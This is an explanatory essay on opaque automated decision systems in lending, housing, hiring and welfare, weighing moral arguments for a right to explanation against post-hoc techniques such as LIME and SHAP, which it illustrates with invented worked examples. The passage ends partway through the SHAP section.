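# Explainable AI and regulatory oversight as remedies for opaque automated decisions

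## Opaque decision systems and the people they decide about

Automated decision systems are programs that make decisions about people or shape decisions that staff then approve. Lenders use them to score loan applicants, employers to sift job candidates, landlords to check tenants, and public agencies to decide who qualifies for benefits. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, often after buying it from a separate provider. The affected person is the person the decision is about. Very often that person cannot find out how the system reached its output, or could not understand the explanation, a condition called opacity. The two most discussed remedies are explainable AI, a family of techniques for showing why a system produced its output, and regulatory oversight, meaning laws that force disclosure, human review and outside scrutiny.

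Not all of these systems involve machine learning. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan separate three kinds of automation. Some software applies rules that officials or managers wrote by hand. Some imitates people's past informal judgements, as essay-grading software imitates teachers. Some derives rules from data by finding patterns that predict an outcome the deployer cares about, such as loan default. The chapter also rejects the common comparison between opaque software and the "black box" of the human mind. It argues that the software mostly replaces bureaucracies rather than single minds, and that bureaucracies, for all their faults, often have procedures for giving reasons and hearing challenges because individual officials are inscrutable.

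### How a score becomes a decision

Take a lender. For each past borrower it holds some features, which are recorded facts such as income, and an outcome, repaid or defaulted. A learning algorithm searches for a formula that turns the features into a number and fits the known outcomes as closely as possible. The formula is the model, and the number it gives for a new applicant is the score. In the ideal case, which the same authors set out in *Classification*, the score is a conditional probability:

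r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

Here Y = 1 stands for default, so r(x) is the share of people with features x who default. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so no lender has enough past borrowers to look up r(x) directly, and the algorithm has to approximate it.

One common approximation is logistic regression, which *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, an online teaching chapter, introduces in plain terms. It adds up the features, each with its own weight, to get the log-odds of the outcome (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment). With invented numbers, a model might read:

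log-odds of default = −2.5 + 1.5 × (share of available credit in use) + 0.6 × (missed payments) − 0.03 × (income in thousands)

An applicant who uses 90% of her credit, has missed two payments and earns 30,000 scores −2.5 + 1.35 + 1.2 − 0.9 = −0.85, which converts to a 30% chance of default.

To turn the applicant's score into a decision, the lender needs a threshold, which depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose refusing someone who would have repaid costs the lender G in lost profit, and lending to someone who defaults costs it L. If the chance of default is p, the expected cost is pL for lending and (1 − p)G for refusing, so the lender does better to refuse when p is greater than G / (G + L). If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50% and the applicant gets her loan. If a default costs nine times as much as a lost customer, the threshold drops to 10% and the lender refuses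 her. Nothing about her has changed, so an explanation that covered only her score would leave out part of the reason for the refusal.

Anyone with a calculator can follow this model, but a larger one, such as a neural network, may combine features through millions of learned numbers, so that the effect of one missed payment depends on everything else in the file. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that even the programmers of such a system do not really know which patterns in the data it has used.

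### Opaque to whom, and why

Complexity is only one reason people cannot tell how a system reaches its decisions. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a scholar of information technology, gave what has become the standard list of three reasons: firms and agencies keep their methods secret, people lack the technical skill to use the information available, and machine learning can be too complex even for experts with full access. A disclosure law can end secrecy, and a trained adviser can make up for missing skill, but neither makes a neural network easier to follow.

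Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, adds that opacity is relative to a person. He defines a system as opaque to someone to the extent that they are not in a position to grasp what caused its outcomes and how different causes would have led to different outcomes. More information does not necessarily help. For example, a rejected applicant who received a correct list of which nodes in a network had fired would still not understand the rejection.

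A tenancy case from Connecticut shows that even a simple screening system can be opaque to the people it affects. In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building so that her son Mikhail, who had a brain injury from an accident, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, ran a check on him with CrimSAFE, a product of the screening firm CoreLogic, and turned him down. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) describes CrimSAFE as a filter that searches criminal records by type of offence, severity and age, using criteria that the housing provider sets. A layperson could follow this process, yet the on-site manager saw only that the check had found a record. The US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*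 (2023) recounts that the leasing staff did not tell Arroyo the reason and sent her to the screening company. CoreLogic would not release the file because her copy of the certificate authorising her to act for her son showed no court seal.

More than seven months after the refusal, WinnResidential told her what the record was: a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. By the following April she had learned that the charge no longer stood. Mikhail moved in that June, after a hearing before the state's human rights commission. (CoreLogic later won in court. The appeal judges held that it had not caused the denial, since WinnResidential made the decision.)

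In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham describe this case as if no one on the landlord's side could see the details. The appeal court's account is, if anything, more telling, because WinnResidential's management could see them, and the housing provider chooses how much its staff see.

The people involved also needed different things. Arroyo needed one fact, the charge, early enough to act on it. The on-site manager needed that fact too, along with the authority to set the result aside and some idea of how often such checks are wrong. A regulator investigating Arroyo's claim in court that the criteria shut out Hispanic applicants would learn almost nothing from Mikhail's file. It would need results for many applicants, broken down by group. With a learned model, even the full list of features could mislead a regulator. *Classification* gives the example of browsing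 history, where one website visit reveals very little about a person's sex but many visits together can reveal it. Even if the developer deletes sex from the data, the learning algorithm can reconstruct it from what remains.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust starts by distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing trusted. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) adopts a common definition of trust in machines as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions when the outcome is uncertain. What trustworthiness includes is less settled. Reliability is the core, but *Update Opacity* (2026) points out that European policy also counts transparency, accountability, privacy and human oversight.

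People may follow an automated system when it is wrong (over-reliance) or ignore it when it is right. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) therefore treats appropriate reliance, rather than trust itself, as the goal of research on automation. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill similarly argues that the aim for trust in general should be to place and refuse it intelligently, by judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable, rather than to increase it.

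According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust in an automated system is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trusting a system that happens to be trustworthy may therefore not be enough. In its answer to Arroyo's complaint, for example, WinnResidential denied knowing the facts behind the screening results because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. Those reports may well have been accurate. But a manager who sees only that a record exists cannot tell an accurate report from a mistaken one, so the reports' accuracy is not what causes the trust, unless somebody has checked many reports and passed on the result.

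Most of this research concerns operators, who can decide when to rely on a tool. The people affected by its decisions seldom have that choice, but they do have to decide whether to accept a decision or fight it. In discussing their situation, Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, prefers the term legitimacy, the belief among those subject to a power that it is exercised rightfully. He argues that even accurate decisions look arbitrary to people who aren't given reasons they can follow.

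### Whose moral agency

Moral agency here means a person's capacity to act for reasons, to plan, to answer for what they do and to hold others to account. The argument about opacity primarily concerns the agency of affected people. Rubel and colleagues divide this agency into practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, and cognitive agency, the ability to form one's own view of what has happened. For months Arroyo could not deal with the charge or know what the refusal was about.

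Whether staff can answer for decisions they do not understand is separate from whether applicants get an explanation, since a bank could hold its staff fully to account and still tell the applicant nothing. A loan officer who passes on a refusal she cannot explain is in an awkward position, and *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that software tends to spread responsibility so widely that a decision seems to come from nobody. This matters for human oversight, which needs a reviewer who can answer for the result.

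Müller separates the question of whether a machine could be a moral agent, with duties of its own, from the ethics of AI systems as objects that humans make and use. The case for explanation concerns what people can know and do, so it does not depend on whether machines can be moral agents.

### The thesis as a chain

The thesis is that opacity stops people from understanding a decision. Without understanding, those who trust the system trust it blindly, and affected people can neither plan for the next decision nor contest the last one. Explanation techniques restore the understanding, and oversight ensures that somebody with the power to correct a decision uses that power. People can then trust the systems that deserve it, and those affected can plan and contest decisions again. The 2019 guidelines of the European Union's expert group on AI include most of this argument under the principle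 of *explicability*. They state that openness about a system builds trust and that nobody can properly contest a decision without it. They also acknowledge that some models cannot be explained, and call for other measures in those cases, such as audits.

The links between opacity and its harms are not equally strong. At least on Vaassen's account, opacity hinders planning almost by definition, because not understanding what causes an outcome includes not knowing how to change it. Contesting a decision takes more than information. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, whose case Rubel and colleagues also describe, lost a job offer at the Red Cross after the screening firm ChoicePoint confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. Unlike Arroyo, she knew what she had to disprove, but ChoicePoint told her that it could not alter its sources. The link to blind trust is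 weaker still, since Vaassen himself grants that a trusted authority could vouch for an opaque system and be right to do so. Even if opacity causes these harms, it does not follow that explanations or human review would remedy them. An explanation may be false, persuasive for the wrong reasons, or useless to the person who receives it, and a human reviewer may have no time to read it.

The systems in question vary a good deal:

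- Rule-based filters such as CrimSAFE apply criteria that people wrote, and are opaque mainly when somebody withholds the criteria or the records.
- Scoring models estimate an outcome from recorded features, for credit, hiring or bail.
- Image classifiers work from pixels, for instance to judge from an X-ray whether a patient's bones have stopped growing.
- Ranking and moderation systems settle whose posts and pages other people see.
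- Self-driving vehicles and other robots act on the physical world, and can injure bystanders who never applied for anything.
- Language-model agents write text and operate other software over many steps, so a decision may rest on a long trail of documents and actions instead of a fixed list of features.

The thesis fits scoring models best, because there a single decision lands on an identifiable person who can ask about it.

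People who agree that opacity does harm still disagree about how to remedy it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics, found a basic tension between scholars who look to transparency and scholars who look to proven reliability, regardless of how the system works inside. The wider debate includes five distinct positions. Philosophers of autonomy argue that people have a moral claim to information about decisions that seriously affect their lives, however accurate the system. Many computer scientists believe that separate methods can explain a complex model's outputs afterwards without changing the model. Cynthia Rudin and others answer that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Lawyers and legislators who favour disclosure duties doubt that deployers will be open about their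 systems unless the law compels them and a regulator can check. Others would test the results instead of asking for reasons, and would rely on a system that proves accurate and fair even if nobody can explain any of its decisions.

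## The case that people are owed an explanation

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) makes the most influential argument for a moral right to explanation. It starts from two cases, one fictional and one real. In the first, from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the police arrest Josef K. Nobody tells him the charge or the rules of the court, and the authorities execute him a year later.

In 2009, only eight per cent of eighth-graders in Washington, D.C., were working at grade level in mathematics. To find weak teachers, the city introduced IMPACT, a complex and proprietary evaluation model built by Mathematica Policy Research. The city used its results in deciding whom to fire, and the dismissed teachers could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

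Vredenburgh's argument runs as follows:

1. A limit on what decision-makers may do counts as a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, protects it better than the alternatives, and comes at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject. (She takes this account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.)
2. People who live under hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
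3. Opacity threatens that interest.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do, at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations from those institutions.

She uses "informed self-advocacy" to mean three abilities: to represent one's interests to the people who make the rules, to plan one's conduct under the existing rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. The Washington teachers lacked all three, since they could not argue about the model's criteria, adjust their teaching to meet them, or show that a score was wrong. The abilities also depend on one another, since it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for a post if an error that nobody will correct can make the effort useless.

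In a hierarchy, the people at the top set the rules and impose sanctions, while knowledge of how the rules work is scattered across departments. Those at the bottom are vulnerable to abuse and have little chance of noticing it. Vredenburgh calls an institution unavoidable if people cannot escape its power or if it distributes goods so important that they have no real option but to deal with it. Both public agencies and private firms can fit this description, so the right to an explanation covers lenders and many employers. It does not cover low-stakes decisions, whoever makes them. The right also applies to decisions made without computers, such as those of Josef K.'s court.

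Why are people owed explanations, rather than just evidence that something has gone wrong? Vredenburgh considers Kyle Behm, who in 2012 and 2013 applied for a string of low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified and got none of them. Every application included a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. No employer had explained anything, so a little evidence seems to have been enough to file a complaint.

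Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score probably won't know that the employer was using the score to judge trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure of it. She needs to know the reasons behind the rule to see what she could object to. That seems right about most applicants. But the example also shows how much expertise matters, because the father used his legal training to turn a single fact into a complaint.

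### Rules, reasons and free advisers

The right covers two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, which people need in order to object to the rule or to how somebody applied it. When a US agency proposes a regulation, for example, it has to publish its reasons along with its request for comments. Without those reasons, most citizens would have nothing useful to say about questions such as whether internet providers should treat all data equally.

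A causal explanation gives the rule and general facts about what tends to produce the outcome the rule rewards. For a loan, these are facts about what leads borrowers to repay, not how the model arrived at one applicant's score. Vredenburgh prefers causal explanations partly because people who act on them become safer borrowers, instead of just improving whatever the model measures. This helps an applicant only if the model registers the improvement. A scoring system may reward one way of becoming creditworthy and ignore another, so the explanation must also include the lender's rule.

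Most people can't use a full explanation of a complex system, a simple one may leave out what mattered, and tailoring explanations to every individual would be hugely expensive. Vredenburgh responds to these difficulties by arguing that decision-makers owe only a high-level description of their rules. Her example is an Australian government system for detecting welfare overpayments. It assumed that claimants earned their income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could correct the mistakes without finding out how the system had handled their own files.

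That system applied a rule somebody had written. For a neural network, Vredenburgh relies on techniques that build a simpler model with explicit rules and check whether its outputs match the original's. She accepts that some of these rules will be a little inaccurate, and thinks how much that matters depends on the stakes. If a system distributes serious harms, or things people are entitled to, the right to an explanation forbids opaque procedures that give people no opportunity to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits, rougher explanations are enough, provided that competitors are equally well informed. She thinks this explains why US law requires lenders to give the main reasons for every refusal but requires employers to justify their hiring practices only when there is evidence of discrimination.

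Vredenburgh also proposes giving people free access to experts and advocates. When Indiana tried automating its welfare system, state senator Vi Simpson complained that people whose refusal notices said "failure to cooperate" could no longer call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. An adviser who hears from many people can also see patterns that none of them could see alone. If dozens of applicants like Behm went to the same office, somebody there might notice that personality tests were shutting them all out. Vredenburgh suggests that the expert could be an AI system where the stakes are lower.

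This proposal makes the right more affordable, but it also changes what people get from it. Someone with a good adviser may win back her benefits without ever understanding the decision, because the adviser understood it for her. Vredenburgh also grants that an explanation cannot overturn anything unless there is a procedure for appeal. (How much explanations help people who do appeal is an empirical matter, and her argument does not settle it.)

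### Planning a life

Vaassen argues that opacity would wrong people even if a system had no other faults. He imagines a government that fills all its jobs using a program called GOV-1, which picks better candidates than any team of people or rival software. Rejected applicants can demand a fresh review by other means, the government answers for errors, and the public trusts it. But nobody can tell how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes for a government job doesn't know whether to aim for higher grades, join an exchange programme or stay in the student union. She also can't sensibly weigh that ambition against her other goals.

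Vaassen argues that opaque systems undermine people's autonomy when deployers use them for life-changing decisions. His argument has three premises: people's ability to shape their lives by planning matters morally, planning for a decision requires knowing what affects it, and opacity, as he defines it, hides what affects it. He adds that opaque systems also reduce people's responsibility. If a candidate doesn't know how to reach a goal, whether she reaches it depends less on her intentions, so she is less responsible if she fails.

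For this purpose, people need to know the dependable patterns linking inputs to outputs before they apply. They don't need an account of the system's inner workings or of every pattern in it. Vaassen contrasts a quirk that raises the chances of a few unusual candidates by 0.02 per cent with the fact that almost nobody gets in without a degree. The argument applies to firms as much as to governments, and he objects that the duty to give reasons in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights doesn't help people who want reasons from a bank or an insurer.

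He doesn't claim that autonomy always outweighs other concerns. If an expensive private university improves a candidate's chances, publishing that fact mainly helps those who can afford the fees. If students learn that debate club counts in an applicant's favour, they will join for the credit, and membership will become a worse sign of skill. Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, goes further, arguing that respect for autonomy is compatible with withholding explanations in some cases.

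Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano made a related argument in 2020 about recourse, meaning what people can change about themselves to get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, summarise it as a claim about agency over time. People can carry out long plans only if the institutions around them are regular, understandable and open to correction, because each goal is usually a means to others. Someone refused a loan may be unable to take a training course, and so miss the job it would have led to. Recourse gives people grounds to trust that they can overcome such a setback.

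Recourse requires a more personal explanation than Vaassen's patterns. It is normally a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the person's features would have changed the decision. Suppose the invented loan applicant from the previous section applies to a lender who refuses anyone with more than a 10% chance of default. Paying off all the credit she uses would bring her log-odds down to −2.2, just under the threshold. So would raising her income from 30,000 to 75,000 while leaving her debts unchanged. Both statements are true, but one would lead her to pay off debt and the other to seek a higher income.

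In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects that whoever picks the counterfactual gains power over the person who receives it. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. Parents could hardly refuse, and they could not question whether the advice made sense. Pamuk concedes that a correct counterfactual widens what people can achieve, but complains that they have to take it on authority, without learning the reasons behind the decision or whether the procedure is reliable.

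This is a good objection to offering only one counterfactual. It is much weaker if the person receives several options and the reasons for the rule, which Vredenburgh's normative explanations would provide. Pamuk is writing about the state, but a lender who chose which of the two routes to mention would have similar power over the applicant.

### Consent and trust

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from the consent that firms often seek before processing people's data. They argue that consent to algorithmic processing is incomplete without an assurance of trust, and that a firm's willingness to explain itself afterwards uniquely helps to provide that assurance. They conclude that informed consent already includes a right to an explanation after the fact.

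The first premise rests on what firms can know in advance. A firm is supposed to explain what it will do before people consent, but if it uses machine learning, it often cannot predict which data its system will rely on or what the system will infer from them. Drawing on Onora O'Neill's work on medical consent, Kim and Routledge argue that a firm asking for consent is inviting people to trust it. In their view, the firm, like someone making a promise, commits itself to following certain norms and to being held accountable if it breaks them.

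They derive two rights from this. People whom a system has harmed or wronged can demand a remedial explanation of what happened and why. Anyone whose data a firm uses can demand an updating explanation of what the firm has done with it, because trust that was reasonable last year may no longer be. The right to updates extends even to people the firm has made no decisions about, such as web users who pick out traffic lights to prove they are human and so supply data that could train image-recognition systems.

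Kim and Routledge's main example of a missing remedial explanation is the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple launched with Goldman Sachs in 2019. David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times his wife Jamie's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs said that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge regard this as a generic explanation and think Jamie Hansson should also have received a specific one.

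For a model that adds up weighted features, they spell out the difference. A generic explanation lists the features with the largest weights, β<sub>k</sub>. A specific one lists the features with the largest impact on person i, which is the weight multiplied by that person's own value:

impact of feature k on person i = β<sub>k</sub> × x<sub>i,k</sub>

In the invented loan model, credit use has a weight of 1.5 and each missed payment has a weight of 0.6, so a generic explanation would make credit use seem far more important. But the applicant has missed two payments, which add 1.2 to her log-odds, nearly as much as the 1.35 from her credit use. If she saw only the generic explanation, she would underestimate how much her missed payments counted against her.

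The argument is aimed at private firms, and its reach depends on consent. Kim and Routledge grant that the right to explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary or where there is good reason to do without it. The argument would therefore do little for a defendant when a court scores their risk without asking for consent.

The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because Kim and Routledge later describe readiness to explain as a fitting sign of trustworthiness but perhaps not the only one. A firm could instead promise compensation. They reply that without an explanation the victim cannot tell who was responsible or what needs putting right, and that a genuine apology includes an account of what happened. This reply works reasonably well against a firm that offers only money, but less well against one that opens its system to independent inspection. Kim and Routledge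 themselves suggest that a government body could hold the right to explanation on users' behalf, much as a medicines regulator reassures patients.

### Power over a whole public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that those who exercise power through computational systems owe explanations to their whole political community, not just to the people they decide about. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Software concentrates this power, as with COMPAS, a secret risk-scoring tool that informs pre-trial detention decisions in the United States. The head of the company behind it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. In the past, this would have taken legislation or a court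 ruling.

His argument has three steps:

1. Good results are not normally enough to justify power. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it, which on his view comes from the authorisation of the people subject to it.
2. Both conditions require publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community can determine whether the powerful are meeting them.
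3. When the powerful use computational systems to decide, they can achieve publicity only by explaining those systems.

In support of step 2, Lazar imagines a state that uses its power for good ends but whose citizens have no way to find out whether it keeps to its own rules. Limits on power are supposed to restore some equality between those who have it and those who don't, and limits that nobody can check do not achieve this. The explanation therefore has to show who set the rules, what they are and whether decisions follow them. It must also give people justified understanding, not just the feeling that they understand.

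The argument applies to private companies whenever they hold this kind of power, and Lazar's examples include credit scoring and social media feeds. He exempts decisions that properly belong to one person alone, such as whom to befriend or what to give away.

A recent visa policy illustrates why individual explanations may not be enough. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups and revoke the visas of the students it identified. Pamuk reports 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half, with no evidence shown to the students. A counterfactual explanation might list the phrases to avoid. Students could then plan around the policy, but they would do so by censoring themselves, and the public would still not know whether the policy was defensible. Pamuk calls instead for a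 system-level justification, a plain public account of how a system distributes benefits and burdens and which political standards officials use to defend it.

Abiri measures legitimacy by what people believe about a power. Where explaining every output isn't feasible, he would accept published principles on what a system is for and what it will not do, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. He applies this to private platforms too, but doubts that they can legitimate themselves. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, may improve how Meta uses its power over speech without showing why Meta should have it. Abiri therefore wants public law to set binding limits on platforms' rulebooks. A standard based on belief has a weakness, because people may accept a system whose explanations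 merely sound convincing. Lazar's demand for justified understanding is better protected against that.

### Staff who have to answer for the result

When a man called Jani asked the Finnish bank OP to explain its automated loan decision, the bank directed him to customer service, according to Response-ability.tech, a website on technology and society. The representative could only repeat a scripted line: "the machine makes an overall assessment using data". Apple's representative was in much the same position when the Hanssons complained.

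The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2020 that such exchanges are central to responsibility. Since Aristotle, philosophers have held that people are responsible for an action only if they control it and know what they are doing. Staff who apply an opaque output may not know what they are doing in this sense. Coeckelbergh added that responsibility is a relation between the person who acts and the person affected, who may demand reasons. A bank that decides about Jani should be able to answer him, and it can do so only through a person who has reasons to give. On this account, staff need explanations largely for the sake of the people they deal with.

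The argument bears on the responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. When a machine learns its own behaviour, its makers may be unable to predict that behaviour and its operators may be unable to control it, so blaming any of them for the harm it does seems unfair. Kevin Baum and colleagues argued in 2022 that closing the gap often requires a person who makes the final decision and can see the system's reasons. Those reasons matter most when she disagrees with the system's recommendation, because without them she can only guess whether the recommendation rests on something she missed. This argument applies to any public or private organisation whose staff act on a system's outputs.

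A bank's tests of a scoring system would not tell a loan officer whether it had handled a particular applicant properly. She might point to them to answer for using the system in general, as a doctor can point to clinical trials to answer for prescribing a drug whose mechanism nobody understands. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives the example of a student with no credit history, who may qualify for a favourable offer if she can tell an adviser in person that she is a student. An officer looking at a low score could allow for that fact only if the officer knew whether the score already reflected it.

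### Whether self-advocacy is enough

Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on what people can do with one. But if IMPACT wrongly rated a teacher who was about to retire and didn't want to appeal, she would still have a complaint, though not mainly about her plans or her chances of reinstatement.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant argue that the wrong lies in how the decision-maker treats the person while deciding. They argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration. Some of these duties are about evidence, and concern accuracy, available evidence that the decision-maker ignores, and evidence that it would be morally wrong to use. Others are practical, and concern, among other things, the rule that turns the evidence into a decision. The lender's threshold in the previous section suggests how such a rule might fall short, because it took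 into account only the lender's losses and not the harm to an applicant who is wrongly refused.

The retiring teacher's complaint makes sense on this view, because the city may have dismissed her on evidence it had not properly examined. But a bank could fulfil these duties by checking every piece of evidence and weighing an applicant's interests with care, and then refuse her without explaining why. Duties of consideration therefore give deployers a strong reason not to use systems they cannot examine, but a weaker reason to tell the applicant anything. Self-advocacy gives them a reason to tell her, so the two arguments are stronger together.

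Huang and Grote name Samuel Dishaw (2025) as another critic who looks for something more basic than self-advocacy. They report that, in his view, a justification must give the reasons for the particular decision. If he is right, Vredenburgh's high-level rules are not enough. Suppose Washington had published a rule that teachers score badly if their pupils improve less than the model predicts. A dismissed teacher would know the rule, and probably the reason for it, but not why the model had predicted more improvement for her own pupils.

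Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that self-advocacy cannot by itself justify a general right to detailed explanation, because such a right would make decisions systematically worse. An explanation that serves self-advocacy has to be true, and someone independent has to be able to check it. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers, whether people or AI systems, have to discover the right criteria as they go along.

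The objection challenges the fourth premise of Vredenburgh's argument, that the drawbacks of providing explanations are tolerable. She can reply that she already adjusts the duty to the stakes, and many computer scientists dispute that explanation must reduce accuracy. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, object more broadly, denying that people have a right to an explanation in most cases. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations that defenders of the right want.

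Cordasco and Véliz think that legality, fairness and trust can each justify a duty to give a detailed explanation where self-advocacy cannot. On that view, a borrower who is refused a loan may well still be owed specific reasons, because the law requires them or because she needs them to detect unfair treatment. A candidate for a new kind of job, whose employer is still working out what the job requires, might not be owed a detailed account of why somebody else got it.

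## The case for explaining black boxes after the fact

Cordasco and Véliz worry that a duty to explain makes decisions worse. Many computer scientists think deployers can avoid this problem by keeping whichever model predicts best and explaining its outputs with a separate method. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A complex model is too hard to understand to serve as its own explanation, so people need a simpler approximation they can interpret, which Lundberg and Lee call an explanation model.

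In credit scoring, complex models bring a limited gain in accuracy. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reviews a decade of comparisons in which combinations of decision trees outperformed neural networks, and outperformed logistic regression by a margin that was "material but not overwhelming". UK financial firms favour one such combination, gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In the Bank of England's survey of 118 firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), gradient boosting made up 32% of the AI uses they reported. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a bank whose credit model consists of several hundred trees still has to give a rejected applicant some explanation. Such a model has no short list of weights that the bank could show her.

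A separate explanation method also works on any model, including ones not yet invented, and lets developers compare rival models on equal terms. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, show why accuracy figures alone can mislead a developer. They trained a program to sort online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of a test set right. Their explanations revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

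Vredenburgh suggested building one simple model to stand in for a whole complex one. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) argue that no stand-in simple enough to read can reproduce a complex model everywhere, and that users can't tell where it goes wrong. They prefer local explanations, which cover one decision at a time. Even an intricate model may behave simply among applicants who are nearly alike.

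### One refused applicant

Suppose that a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and that the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.62. The applicant who wants an explanation has a low income and one missed payment. A reference applicant, who serves as the point of comparison, has a normal income and no missed payments. With everything else in the file held constant, the model gives these invented scores:

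| Income | Missed payment | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 0.70 | Approved |
| Normal | Yes | 0.65 | Approved |
| Low | No | 0.60 | Refused |
| Low | Yes | 0.40 | Refused |

A low income alone lowers the model's output by 0.10, and a missed payment alone lowers it by 0.05. Together they lower it by 0.30, because the model applies an extra penalty to the combination. A model that only added up points for each feature could not do this. Such patterns make complex models both more accurate and harder to explain.

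### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, estimates which features the model responds to in the neighbourhood of one person, and how strongly. Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced it in their 2016 paper. It works in four steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text, the patches of an image or, here, "low income" and "missed payment". The model itself may use quite different inputs.
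2. Create variations of the case by switching parts off at random, and record the model's output for each variation.
3. Give more weight to variations that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the recorded outputs. Its weights are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that solves

ξ(x) = arg min<sub>g ∈ G</sub> L(f, g, π<sub>x</sub>) + Ω(g)

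Here x is the case, f is the original model and G is the set of simple models g that LIME can choose from. L adds up the squared gaps between the outputs of f and g across the variations, each weighted by π<sub>x</sub>. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variation's distance from the case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of features.

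For the refused applicant, switching a part off means replacing her value with the reference applicant's. Suppose all four combinations come up equally often and each part switched off divides a variation's weight by four. The fitted weights are then −0.22 for low income and −0.17 for the missed payment. If σ is so large that all four variations count equally, the fitted weights shrink to −0.175 and −0.125. Both pairs are valid because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes, but somebody has to choose the size.

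Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If the model's behaviour is far from linear even close to the case, no linear explanation will fit it, although LIME can at least measure the fit on its own variations and report it. An explanation can also fail because it uses the wrong parts. A list of image patches, for example, cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour covers the whole picture. Still, the method was practical from the start, and could explain one output of a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

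### SHAP: dividing up the score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from the gap between a person's score and a baseline score and divides that gap among her features. Lundberg and Lee took the rule for dividing it from Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in the 1950s how to share the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed. For each feature i, the Shapley formula gives an attribution φ<sub>i</sub>:

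φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ F∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and S runs through every subset that leaves out feature i. The value v(S) is the expected output when the features in S have this person's values and the rest are unknown. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when feature i joins the subset. That change depends on which features have already joined, so the first bracket weights the changes to average them over every possible order of joining.

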